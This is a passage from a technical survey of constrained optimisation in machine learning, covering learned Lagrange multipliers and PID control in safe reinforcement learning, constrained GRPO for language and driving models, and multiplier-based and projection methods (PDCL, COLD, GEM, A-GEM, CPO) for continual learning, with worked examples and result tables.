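Tessler and colleagues' algorithm, RCPO, also handles limits that don't fit the way a critic learns. A critic learns recursively, treating the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A discounted sum of costs fits this pattern, but many natural limits don't, such as one on a motor's average torque (turning force) over an episode or on the probability of a crash. RCPO therefore uses two versions of the cost. The critic and the policy train on the altered reward r − λc, discounted in the usual way, while RCPO updates the multiplier λ using the quantity the designer wants to limit. The discounted cost is only a proxy for that quantity, and the proof that RCPO ends at a feasible policy assumes that every local minimum of the discounted cost is feasible.

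In a small grid world, a rover had to reach a goal past rocks that would wreck it. RCPO learned faster and more steadily than a Lagrangian method without a critic, whether the permitted chance of failure was 1% or 50%. Tessler and colleagues then trained six simulated robots to move forward while keeping average torque below 25%, to protect their motors. They compared RCPO with fixed weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. Each cell below gives the average torque, then the reward.

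| Robot | No penalty | Fixed weight of 0.1 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | 32.8%, 16.5 | 24%, 72.7 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2610.7 | 15.7%, 865.9 | 26%, 1138.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2989.5 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1547.1 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3364.1 | 13.6%, 823.5 | 25.2%, 591.6 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617.1 | 28.5%, 1151.8 | 24.3%, 606.1 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1313.1 | 16.6%, 1012.2 | 15.2%, 1031.5 |

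This is good evidence that weights don't transfer between robots. A weight of 0.1 worked well for Ant, left Swimmer and Humanoid over the limit, and stopped HalfCheetah from moving forward at all. It is weaker evidence that a learned multiplier beats a well-tuned weight, because the positive weights tested were at least a thousandfold apart and RCPO ended slightly over the limit on three of the six robots. The figures are also noisy. Walker2d ended inside the limit without any penalty, with more than five times RCPO's reward, but ended at 28.4% with a negligible weight of 0.00001.

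### Overshoot

Consider the Point robot with a cost limit of 25, η = 0.035 and λ starting at 0. If the cost is 35 for ten epochs, λ rises by 0.035 × 10 = 0.35 per epoch and reaches 3.5. If this penalty then brings the cost down to 20, λ falls by only 0.035 × 5 = 0.175 per epoch and takes twenty epochs to return to zero. For most of that time, the robot is more cautious than it needs to be and gives up reward. Once the penalty is gone, the robot goes back to cutting through hazards, and the cycle can start again.

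Over the thirty epochs, the average cost is (10 × 35 + 20 × 20)/30 = 25, which equals the limit. If λ returns to its starting value without being clipped at zero, the excesses and shortfalls must have cancelled out. A training run can therefore meet its limit on average while exceeding it in a third of its epochs.

The same delay explains why the cost and the multiplier peak at different times. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks when the cost falls back to the limit of 25. Stooke and colleagues identify this as the behaviour of a badly tuned *integral controller*, which reacts only to the accumulated error. John Platt and Alan Barr analysed these oscillations in 1988.

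The small problem from the first section, minimising (x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1, shows the mathematics. Let x and λ change continuously, with x moving down the slope of the Lagrangian and λ growing at a rate of α(x − 1). While λ is positive, the two equations combine into

x″ + 2x′ + α(x − 1) = 0

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The spring pulls x towards 1 with strength α, and the friction coefficient is 2. If α is above 1, the friction is too weak to stop x from swinging back and forth across the limit before it settles. Stopping the swings without slowing the multiplier down requires more friction.

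### Proportional, integral and derivative control

Engineers solved this problem long ago for thermostats and motors with PID control, which reacts to the present error and its rate of change as well as to its running total. Stooke and colleagues applied it to the multiplier. In each epoch, Δ is the cost minus the limit, and

I = max(0, previous I + Δ)

D = max(0, cost − previous cost)

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D)

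K_P, K_I and K_D are chosen constants, called gains. When K_P = K_D = 0, this is the ordinary update with K_I in place of η.

The *proportional* term K_P Δ reacts to the present excess. With K_I = 0.035 as before and K_P = 0.1, λ jumps to 1.35 instead of 0.35 in the first epoch at a cost of 35, and it reaches 4.5 after ten epochs. When the cost then drops to 20, the proportional term changes at once from +1 to −0.5 and λ falls to about 2.8, whereas the ordinary multiplier would fall only from 3.5 to about 3.3. In the spring equation, a proportional term of strength β raises the friction from 2 to 2 + β, so with β = 2, oscillations begin only when α is above 4.

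The *integral* term K_I I is still necessary because the proportional term falls to zero when the cost reaches the limit. The robot usually needs a lasting penalty to keep its cost at the limit, and only the running total provides one.

The *derivative* term K_D D responds to a rising cost, even below the limit. Suppose K_D is also 0.1, the running total is zero and the cost rises from 20 to 24. The derivative term adds 0.4 and the proportional term subtracts 0.1, so λ becomes 0.3 while the cost is still below the limit. The derivative term is zero when the cost falls, so it doesn't counteract the decrease.

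Stooke and colleagues found that the ordinary update produced overshoot or slow oscillations in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. For Doggo, a four-legged robot that had to press buttons, adding the proportional term removed the oscillations at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 while keeping returns high. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

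Raising K_I alone also made the swings smaller, the opposite of its effect in the spring example. This is probably because these robots' costs were still rising as they learned the task, and a fast multiplier responded to the rise sooner. But raising K_I also reduced the return. The multiplier jumped between its extremes from one epoch to the next, leaving the policy little time to learn the task under a steady penalty. Proportional control gave most of the same safety benefit with a much steadier multiplier. On four tasks with different robots, it reduced total violations across a wide range of K_I values, which makes K_I easier to choose.

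They also addressed reward scale. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the best policy stays the same but the right multiplier becomes ten times as large, so every gain needs retuning. They rescaled the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, so that λ = 1 always gives the two equal weight. On the Point robot's goal task, learning was then nearly identical with rewards at 0.1, 1 and 10 times their normal size.

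### What practitioners use now

The full PID controller has not displaced the simple update. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. On a task with a wheeled robot, PID control had a slightly lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th-percentile cost (83 against 64). Spoor and colleagues likewise found no update rule that was best across all tasks and limits.

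According to Spoor and colleagues, PPO is still the most widely used algorithm for Lagrangian methods. They run the ordinary update with η = 0.035 and a starting multiplier of 1, and they use Stooke and colleagues' gradient rescaling throughout. For PID control, they omit the derivative term, which they describe as the most common setting, and set the proportional and integral gains to 0.0001. Exceeding the limit by 10 then adds only 0.001 to λ through the proportional term. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains between 0.1 and 1, at least a thousand times larger, so results with the smaller gains are weak evidence about their strongly damped 2020 controller.

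### Language and driving models

Researchers had already combined PPO with learned multipliers in language models, notably in Safe RLHF. But developers now train many large models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no critic. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers. GRPO computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

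*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds constraints to this method. It divides a total weight of 1 among the reward and the constraints, a scheme from Roy and colleagues. This prevents the multiplier from becoming extremely large when a constraint is hard to satisfy, but several violated constraints can leave almost no weight for the reward.

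The obvious way to combine the pieces is to compute one score per answer, λ_R × reward − λ_C × cost, and then normalise it. Girgis and colleagues show that the effective weight on each piece then becomes

λ × (standard deviation of that piece) / (standard deviation of the combined score)

Suppose the reward has a weight of 0.7 and the cost a weight of 0.3. If the answers in a group have a standard deviation of 0.1 in reward and 0.5 in cost, multiplying each weight by its standard deviation gives 0.07 for the reward and 0.15 for the cost. The cost then counts about twice as much as the reward, although its weight is less than half the reward's. The divisor also depends on the multipliers, so raising one of them changes the effective weights of the other terms.

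The paper's fix is to normalise the reward and each cost separately before combining them using the multipliers. A weight of 0.3 then means 0.3 of a standardised signal in every group. The paper acknowledges that this method no longer optimises exactly the original Lagrangian. For a single prompt, combining the signals first and then normalising would keep the Lagrangian's direction, because it divides the whole update by one number. Normalising separately changes that direction but makes the multipliers easier to steer with, so the case for it depends on its results.

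In a 10 × 10 grid world, an agent had to reach a goal while limiting how often it stepped on lava and how often its battery ran low to 1% each. When the agent trained on scores that were combined before normalisation, both rates fell almost to zero early on and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. When the scores were normalised separately, the rates rose towards their limits and learning varied less across five runs.

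The driving test used a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model that planned four seconds of driving at a time. Girgis and colleagues set targets of 99% for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying in the drivable area and driving in the right direction. The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and a serious violation reduces a scene's score to zero. The first two columns of figures below are for real scenes.

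| Method | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, hand-tuned fixed weights, separate normalisation | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, separate normalisation | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.774 | 0.516 |
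| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.737 | 0.536 |

The learned multipliers helped, but the order of normalisation mattered. When the scores were combined before normalisation, the drivable-area constraint received nearly all the weight, yet the model missed its target and kept favouring progress along the route. When each score was normalised separately, compliance improved within about 1,000 training steps. At around 2,500 steps, when collisions began to increase, the weight shifted to the collision constraint. Even so, the best version missed all three 99% targets on these difficult test scenes, and the older PPO-Lagrangian did better on synthetic scenes.

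Girgis and colleagues also trained language models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They rewarded short answers and treated correctness, correct formatting and giving a whole number as constraints. The share of correct answers was:

| Model size | Constrained GRPO, combined first | Constrained GRPO, separate normalisation | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
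| 3 billion | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
| 7 billion | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

Combining before normalising hurt the largest model most, because the model shortened its answers to about 120 tokens (word fragments) and got fewer of them right. With separate normalisation, its answers averaged 257 tokens. PPO-Lagrangian was slightly more accurate on this model, but it used 328 tokens per answer and also required training a critic.

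## The case for a learned multiplier in continual learning

A designer can set a limit on the loss on an old task, just as they can limit how many unsafe steps a robot may take. Elenter and colleagues argue that continual learning is a constrained problem by nature, because its goal is to learn something new without forgetting, and that researchers should solve it as one. Most researchers take other approaches. Elastic weight consolidation penalises movement away from the old weights, while GEM and A-GEM correct updates that conflict with old tasks. *CRL-VLA* (2026), a method for robot models that act on images and instructions, starts from a constrained objective and forms its Lagrangian, but the multipliers in its training loss are hyperparameters, so in practice they are fixed penalty weights.

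### One limit per old task

Elenter and colleagues call their own method Primal-Dual Continual Learning (PDCL). Suppose a network is learning task t and the replay buffer holds some examples of each earlier task k. The designer sets a forgetting tolerance εₖ for each of those tasks, and the Lagrangian is

L(θ, λ) = loss on task t + Σₖ λₖ(average loss on the stored examples of task k − εₖ)

For each new task, the algorithm runs as follows:

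1. Start from the previous task's network and reset the multipliers.
2. Take one or more gradient steps on the network's weights to lower L.
3. Update each multiplier by dual ascent, using the average loss on that task's stored examples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.
5. Use the final multipliers to divide the buffer among the tasks, including the new one.
6. Fill each task's slots with examples.

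The tolerances are constants, so they don't affect the gradient in step 2. The network trains on the new task's loss plus a weighted sum of the losses on stored examples, much as in ordinary replay. Ordinary replay uses a preset weight or one that depends on the number of tasks so far, whereas PDCL learns a separate weight for each old task.

In the theory of constrained reinforcement learning, the multiplier should move more slowly than the policy. Elenter and colleagues instead use multiplier step sizes two to ten times those for the weights. These step sizes are only loosely comparable, because their optimiser, Adam, rescales the weight updates. Still, a fast multiplier is less risky in continual learning, because the algorithm can measure the old losses at any time and temporary forgetting does no harm.

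### When the limits can be met

The tolerances may be impossible to satisfy together if the tasks are too different. To measure similarity, Elenter and colleagues take the set of best models for each task. Two tasks are within a distance s of each other if every best model for either task lies within s of some best model for the other. If this holds for every pair among T tasks, they prove that a single model can keep its loss on every task to at most

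best loss on that task + M × s × (T − 1)/T

where M is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the model's outputs change. With five tasks, M = 1 and s = 0.1, a tolerance of 0.08 above each task's best loss is enough. The proof averages the outputs of the separate best models, so it assumes that one network can reproduce that average. The designer also can't calculate s in advance, because the later tasks haven't arrived yet.

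### The Ideal Continual Learner

In *The Ideal Continual Learner*, Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023) studied the strictest possible limits. Their ideal learner finds every setting of the weights that minimises the loss on task 1, then keeps only those with the lowest loss on task 2, and so on. If at least one setting minimises every task's loss, this is equivalent to solving the constrained problem with each εₖ equal to the best achievable loss on task k, and the learner never forgets. Nobody can yet build one for a neural network, since it must track the whole set of best solutions rather than a single one.

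Peng and colleagues prove that when all tasks share a best solution, minimising any weighted sum of the task losses gives the same solutions as the ideal learner, provided every weight is positive. If all the old data were available, a learned multiplier would therefore have no advantage over a fixed weight. They also prove that replay with equal weights comes close to the ideal learner if the buffer is large enough, although their bound is only useful with far more examples than network parameters. The case for learned multipliers thus rests mainly on tasks that compete with each other.

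When tasks compete, the ideal learner can get stuck. For example, a network with two weights might have loss (θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)² on task 1 and (θ₁ + θ₂ − 2)² on task 2. The solutions to the two tasks form parallel lines. Peng and colleagues use this case as a warning. The ideal learner keeps the sum of the weights at 1 and makes no progress on task 2. A positive tolerance ε on task 1 lets the sum rise to 1 + √ε, and the multiplier is then (1 − √ε)/√ε.

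| Tolerance on task 1 | Best sum of the weights | Loss on task 2 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 1.2 | 0.64 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 0.81 | 9 |
| 0.0001 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 99 |

As the tolerance approaches zero, the multiplier grows without bound, so a learned multiplier needs a tolerance above zero to settle. Peng and colleagues also analyse a relaxed learner, which adds an allowance for sampling error to each limit. They point out that if the limits come from the application instead of from the old tasks' best losses, the problem becomes ordinary constrained learning, which other researchers had already solved with Lagrange multipliers. They left that approach to future work, and PDCL uses it.

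### What each multiplier measures

The main theorem of Elenter and colleagues makes precise the idea that a multiplier is the price of remembering a task. Let P be the lowest loss on the new task that a sufficiently flexible model can reach within the tolerances. If the tolerance on task k changes by γ, their proof gives, with high probability,

new P − old P ≥ −λₖγ − ω|γ|

where ω is an error term. Suppose λₖ = 6 and ω = 1. Loosening the tolerance by 0.01 then lowers the best loss on the new task by at most 0.07, and tightening it by 0.01 raises that loss by at least 0.05. The guarantee runs in one direction only. If the multiplier is high, tightening the limit is sure to hurt, and if it is low, loosening the limit can't help much. But a high multiplier doesn't guarantee that loosening the limit will help.

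The proof first considers a model flexible enough to represent any function in a broad class. Common losses are convex in a model's outputs even though they aren't convex in its weights, so standard results give the exact price for this model. The proof then bounds the distance between that price and the multiplier calculated from a real network and a finite buffer:

ω² = (2/μ)[Mν(1 + Σλ) + 6ζ(1 + Δ)]

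Here ν measures how far the network falls short of full flexibility, and ζ is the sampling error, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples from the task that has the fewest. Δ is the larger of two sums of multipliers, one for the real network and one for the ideal model, and μ is the curvature of the dual function. A larger network and a larger buffer both make the multipliers more reliable.

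The paper's lower bound on μ falls as the multipliers grow, unless the designer adds a regularisation term for them. The guarantee is therefore weakest when remembering old tasks interferes most with learning the new one. Since ν is also hard to determine for a real network, the theorem better supports using the multipliers to rank the old tasks by difficulty than treating them as exact measures of this interference.

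### Dividing the replay buffer

PDCL uses this ranking to give difficult tasks more space. For a buffer of B slots after t tasks, the rule is

slots for task k = B × (αλₖ/Σλ + (1 − α)/t)

The designer chooses α between 0 and 1. The task just learned has no limit on its loss yet, so Elenter and colleagues give it an artificial multiplier, which adds up the task's excess loss during training.

Suppose the buffer has 300 slots, the three tasks have multipliers of 6, 3 and 1, and α = ½. Dividing half of the slots in proportion to the multipliers gives the tasks 90, 45 and 15. Dividing the other half equally gives each task 50 more, for totals of 140, 95 and 65. With α = 0 each task would get 100, and with α = 1 the split would be 180, 90 and 30.

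The equal share matters because a task that is easy to remember now may conflict with a later one. Without that share, a multiplier of zero would remove all of the earlier task's examples. But the rule can't restore examples that are already gone, so if only 120 examples of the first task remain, the rule can't give it 140.

Elenter and colleagues also describe a more careful rule based on sampling error, which falls by less with each example added to a task. The rule sets each task's number of slots, nₖ, to minimise Σ λₖ√(log nₖ/nₖ). If we ignore the logarithm, the best nₖ is proportional to λₖ^(2/3), which gives about 155, 98 and 47 slots in the same example.

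### One limit per example

An average can hide a badly forgotten example. Two stored scans with losses of 0.01 and 0.09 meet an average limit of 0.05, although the network may now misread the second one. PDCL-S, the finer version of the method, puts a separate limit on each example, so each has its own multiplier.

PDCL-S also uses these multipliers to choose what to store. Within each task's share of the buffer, the chance of keeping an example is proportional to its multiplier. An example with a multiplier of 0 doesn't restrict learning on the new task, so the method treats it as uninformative. Examples with high multipliers tend to lie near the boundaries between classes, where a small change in the network can change its answer. But mislabelled examples can also have high multipliers, because the predictions of a network that has learned the task properly will keep differing from their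 labels.

### How well it works

Elenter and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks. In all of them the network had to choose among every class it had seen, with no indication of which task an example belonged to.

| Benchmark | Material | Classes per task | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential MNIST | handwritten digits | 2 | 0.005 |
| SpeechCommands | spoken words | 2 | 0.02 |
| OrganA | abdominal CT scans | 2 | 0.05 |
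| Tiny-ImageNet | small photographs | 4 | 0.08 |

The PDCL experiments added the parts of the method one at a time and averaged the results over five random seeds. The simplest variant, PDCL₀, learns the weights on the old losses but divides the buffer equally. It improved on plain replay with fixed weights, which is the most direct evidence for the multiplier. Dividing the buffer according to the multipliers improved the results again. Choosing individual examples was less reliable. The methods had comparatively high accuracy and low forgetting for almost all benchmarks and buffer sizes.

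The weakest results came from the speech task with a small buffer, where PDCL did only modestly well and choosing examples by multiplier did not help. Based on the theorem, this may be because a few stored examples give a poor estimate of the multiplier. Another possible reason is that setting a separate limit for every example makes the dual function harder to maximise. In some settings, no method beat plain replay by a significant margin.

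Elenter and colleagues say the tolerance is often a design requirement, but they chose the tolerances in the table by grid search, while they used published settings for the rival methods. If a designer has to search for the right limit, a learned multiplier loses much of its advantage over a fixed weight. It keeps some because the loss of a model trained without constraints is a natural starting point for the limit. Tolerances about 10% above that loss worked well, and the results weren't very sensitive to the exact value.

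All of these networks are small by current standards, and Elenter and colleagues noted that few researchers had tried constrained continual learning on language models. *From Weights to Features* (2026) tries this but does not learn the multipliers, on the grounds that training them alongside the model is often unstable. It subtracts a quadratic penalty on the multipliers from the Lagrangian so that they can be solved for directly. For example, with a penalty of λ²/(2β), the best multiplier is β times the current excess, which adds (β/2) × excess² to the training loss.

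This is in effect a fixed penalty that switches off below the limit. It has the same weakness as a purely proportional controller, because its pull disappears once the model meets the limit. In the earlier problem of minimising (x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1, β = 4 leaves x at 1.67 and β = 100 leaves it at 1.04. The paper notes that the penalty becomes a hard constraint only as β goes to infinity.

### Forgetting as a queue

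Shah, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty*, focus on how forgetting builds up over a long sequence of tasks. They use drift-plus-penalty, a method from communications engineering. Neely (2014), in *A Simple Convergence Time Analysis of Drift-Plus-Penalty for Stochastic Optimization*, gives the example of a wireless base station that must use as little power as possible while sending each user's data as fast as it arrives. If data arrives faster than the station sends it, a queue grows. Engineers can also represent any limit on an average as a *virtual queue*, a running total of how far the quantity has exceeded its limit.

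Shah and colleagues' method, COLD, keeps one virtual queue for each old task. Every queue starts at 0, and after each new task the method updates it:

Qₖ ← max(0, Qₖ + loss on task k − reference loss on task k − δ)

The tolerance δ is the increase in loss that the designer allows. Suppose δ = 0.05 and the loss on the first task's stored examples rises from 0.10 to 0.25 while the network learns the second task. The queue grows to 0.10. If learning the third task adds only 0.02 to the loss, the queue shrinks to 0.07.

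To learn the next task, the network minimises

V × loss on the new task + Σₖ Qₖ(loss on task k − reference loss on task k − δ)

where V is a positive number that the designer chooses. The longer a task's queue, the more its loss counts.

The reference loss in this example comes from the previous model, as in the basic version of COLD, so δ limits the rate of forgetting rather than the total. If the loss on an old task rises by 0.04 with every new task, its queue stays empty, even though the loss has risen by 0.8 after twenty tasks. A second version, COLD-ORACLE, compares the current loss with the best that any earlier model achieved on the task. This prevents such gradual forgetting but requires storing the earlier models.

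### The trade-off set by V

Shah and colleagues prove two bounds for networks that minimise this objective exactly. The average gap in new-task loss between COLD and an ideal constrained learner is at most of order 1/V, and the average queue length is at most of order V, so raising V tightens the first bound but loosens the second. The queue bound also grows when successive tasks differ more and when the buffer represents the old data poorly. If the network takes only one gradient step per task, part of the first bound depends on how much the tasks differ and doesn't shrink as V grows.

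A long queue is not quite the same as severe forgetting. Neely shows that the average excess over t rounds is at most Q/t, so if the queue stops growing, any average excess shrinks toward zero. But in Neely's analysis, coming within about ε of both the best objective and the limits takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds, with V = 1/ε. Ignoring constants, V = 100 would need about 10,000 rounds, but a round in COLD is an entire task, and its main benchmarks have 5 or 20 tasks.

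### A queue is a rescaled multiplier

Shah and colleagues say that each queue acts like a Lagrange multiplier, but they also present the queues as a simpler and cheaper alternative to the usual dual updates. To compare the two, divide the training objective by V and write λₖ for Qₖ/V. The objective becomes

loss on the new task + Σₖ λₖ(loss on task k − reference loss on task k − δ)

and the queue update becomes

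λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + (1/V) × excess)

This is dual ascent with a step size of 1/V. The queue is the multiplier times V and is updated with the same arithmetic. Neely also describes drift-plus-penalty as closely related to the dual subgradient algorithm, a general form of dual ascent. *SAMBAR* (2026) uses the standard term, dual variable, for a quantity that accumulates violations in the same way.

The trade-off also follows from the rescaling. In the problem with x ≤ 1, the multiplier has to reach 4, so the queue has to reach 4V. Since the queue grows only by the amount of each violation, the violations along the way add up to 4V. That is 4 when V = 1, as in the table for dual ascent in the first section, and 40 when V = 10. A large V means small dual steps, which keep the multiplier steadier but let the model exceed its limit for longer.

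The main difference between COLD and PDCL is timing. PDCL resets its multipliers for each task and updates them throughout training. COLD carries its queues over between tasks but updates them only when a task ends, so it trains on each task with a fixed penalty. As the algorithm is written, a task's queue also stays at 0 while the network learns the next task, so the most recently learned task has no protection until the network has had a chance to forget it.

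### COLD's results

Shah and colleagues tested both versions on image benchmarks in which the network is given the task each test image belongs to, an easier setting than the one Elenter and colleagues used. Each cell below gives the final average accuracy, then forgetting, which is the average drop from a task's best accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. The "best rival" is the most accurate of the other methods they tested.

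| Benchmark and buffer size | Plain replay | Best rival | COLD | COLD-ORACLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-CIFAR10, 600 | 79.3%, 0.09 | 85.0%, 0.02 | 84.9%, 0.07 | 85.7%, 0.06 |
| Split-CIFAR10, 1,000 | 82.0%, 0.02 | 86.1%, 0.02 | 85.9%, 0.09 | 87.9%, 0.05 |
| Split-CIFAR100, 1,000 | 57.6%, 0.08 | 67.3%, 0.06 | 68.0%, 0.10 | 67.4%, 0.18 |
| Split-CIFAR100, 5,000 | 68.6%, 0.34 | 73.8%, 0.02 | 74.6%, 0.05 | 75.6%, 0.05 |
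| Split-TinyImageNet, 2,000 | 23.9%, 0.03 | 56.7%, 0.06 | 55.1%, 0.10 | 56.7%, 0.08 |
| Split-TinyImageNet, 5,000 | 49.3%, 0.15 | 60.1%, 0.03 | 61.4%, 0.07 | 62.2%, 0.02 |

Both versions were more accurate than plain replay in every setting. COLD was more accurate than the best rival in three settings and less accurate in three, always by less than two percentage points. The averages come from three runs, and many of the standard deviations are between one and three points, so most of these differences could be noise. COLD also forgot more than the best rival in all six settings, and COLD-ORACLE did so in five. Shah and colleagues attribute this to a greater emphasis on learning new tasks, but the result is awkward for a method meant to control forgetting.

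COLD's clearest success was on Permuted MNIST, the digit images with shuffled pixels that Kirkpatrick and colleagues had used to test elastic weight consolidation. COLD reached 91.3% accuracy with forgetting of 0.04, while the best competing method reached 78.7% with forgetting of 0.06.

The tolerances were often very loose. On Split-TinyImageNet, COLD used δ = 2. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a model that guesses evenly among a task's ten classes has a loss of about 2.3, so this limit would let the network forget almost everything about a task in one step. Shah and colleagues used different values of V and δ for different benchmarks and buffer sizes. On Split-CIFAR100, V = 1 caused the least forgetting but gave poor accuracy, and V = 100 gave a better balance. They did not compare COLD with PDCL, so it is unclear whether carrying the multipliers over from task to task works better than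 resetting them.

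## The case for correcting every update

Supporters of correcting every update think that meeting a limit only by the end of training is too weak a standard. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a new product. The arm could damage the factory or injure people nearby long before training ends, and an ordinary multiplier guarantees only that the final policy meets the limit. When OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019, it also described the goal as agents that respect their constraints during training.

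In continual learning, the same concern applies to networks that are in use while they learn. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, want a model that can handle any of its tasks at any moment, even though it sees each training example only once. Deployed language models raise a similar concern. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), fine-tuning updates can weaken a model's safety training even when the data is harmless.

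The proposed remedy is projection, which corrects any update that would break a limit before it takes effect.

### Correcting one update

Suppose a network has two weights, and training on a new task would move them in the direction (3, −1). Performance on stored examples from an old task improves fastest in the direction (0, 1). Multiplying the two directions entry by entry and adding the results gives 3 × 0 + (−1) × 1 = −1. The negative sign means that a small step in the new task's direction would make the old task worse. The nearest direction that avoids this is (3, 0), which keeps the change to the first weight and cancels the change to the second.

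In general, if d is the proposed direction and a is the old task's improvement direction, the corrected direction is

d + va, with v = max(0, −(d·a)/(a·a))

Here v = 1, so the corrected update is (3, −1) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 0). If d·a is zero or positive, v is 0 and the update is unchanged.

*Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) uses this rule in its method, averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM). At each step, A-GEM draws a random batch of stored examples from all the old tasks and uses the direction that reduces their average loss as a reference.

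A-GEM simplifies Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's original method, GEM, which gives each old task its own constraint. GEM looks for the direction z that solves a *quadratic program*, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints:

minimise ½|z − d|² subject to z·aₖ ≥ 0 for every old task k

Solving this directly would be slow because z has one entry for each of the network's weights, and the image network in Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's tests had 1,109,240 weights. But the solution always has the form d + Σ vₖaₖ, with every vₖ at least 0, so GEM only has to find the vₖ. There are at most 19 of them in a sequence of 20 tasks.

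A second old task shows how the two methods differ. Suppose its improvement direction is (−1, 1), so the average over both old tasks is (−0.5, 1). The last three columns show how fast each task improves for a small step.

| Method | Direction | Multipliers | New task | Old task 1 | Old task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | (3, −1) | none | 10 | −1 | −4 |
| A-GEM | (2, 1) | 2 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
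| GEM | (1, 1) | 0 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A-GEM protects average performance on the old tasks but still harms the second one. GEM harms neither old task but loses four fifths of the progress on the new task. The first old task has a multiplier of 0 because the correction for the second task already protects it.

### Constrained policy optimisation

For a robot, the equivalent method is constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues designed to keep every policy during training close to the limit. The exact reward and cost of a new policy are unknown until the robot tries it, so CPO predicts them with a linear model that is accurate only near the current policy. It also limits how far the policy can change in one update, a restriction known as a *trust region*. Each update solves

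maximise g·Δ subject to c + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

where Δ is the change in the network's weights, g and b are the gradients of the reward and the cost, and c is the current cost minus the limit. The last condition approximately holds the average KL divergence between the old and new policies to at most δ. H is a Fisher information matrix, like the one in elastic weight consolidation (EWC), but CPO uses it to measure how much a change in the weights alters the policy's behaviour.

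One round of CPO goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy and estimate g, b, c and H from the episodes.
2. If some step inside the trust region meets the predicted limit, take the one with the highest predicted reward.
3. If no such step exists, make a *recovery step*, which ignores the reward and lowers the cost as fast as the trust region allows.
4. Check the proposed policy against estimates from the same episodes, and shorten the step until it passes.

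Suppose g is (3, −1) and b is (0, −1), so raising the second weight lowers the cost. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the trust region allow any step of length 1 or less.

| Cost minus limit | Step | Multiplier on the cost |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (0.95, −0.32) | 0 |
| −0.1 | (0.99, −0.10) | 0.70 |
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 0.5 | (0.87, 0.50) | 2.73 |
| 2 | (0, 1), a recovery step | none |

In the first row, the step that is best for the reward keeps the cost below the limit. When the cost starts closer to the limit, CPO uses all the remaining room. In the fourth row, the robot is over its limit, so the step has to reduce the cost while still gaining some reward. In the last row, no single step can reduce the cost enough. GEM has no equivalent of the first two rows because it forbids any predicted increase in an old task's loss.

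The limit still applies to the average cost of an episode, not to every state. Achiam and colleagues prove that if CPO solves its trust-region problem without the linear approximation, the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) × γε/(1 − γ)²

Here d is the cost limit, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest change in expected cost in any state from using the new policy for one action. Smaller steps tighten the bound slowly, because δ must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the possible excess.

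The guarantee is weak with ordinary settings. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the discounted cost can exceed the limit by up to about 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost of any policy is at most 100, so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches about 0.07. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would always stay within the limit, but its steps would be too small to be practical. In most of their experiments, they added a safety margin by including in the cost the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state.

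### The multipliers inside the correction

GEM, A-GEM and CPO all compute Lagrange multipliers. In A-GEM's formula, which Chaudhry and colleagues derive from a Lagrangian, v is the multiplier for the constraint that the old tasks' average loss must not rise. CPO steps in the direction H⁻¹(g − λb), where λ is the multiplier on the cost. When the robot is exactly at its limit and H scales all the weights equally, as in the table's third row, this is A-GEM's correction with the same multiplier of 1. In this case, a method for keeping a robot safe and a method for preventing a classifier from forgetting make the same calculation, which is the closest formal link between the two fields.

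These multipliers also equal the learned multipliers at the solution. In the first section's problem of minimising (x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1, the proposed direction at x = 1 is 4 and the direction that lowers x is −1. A-GEM's formula gives v = 4, which dual ascent approaches over many rounds. The two methods agree whenever a single constraint is active at the solution.

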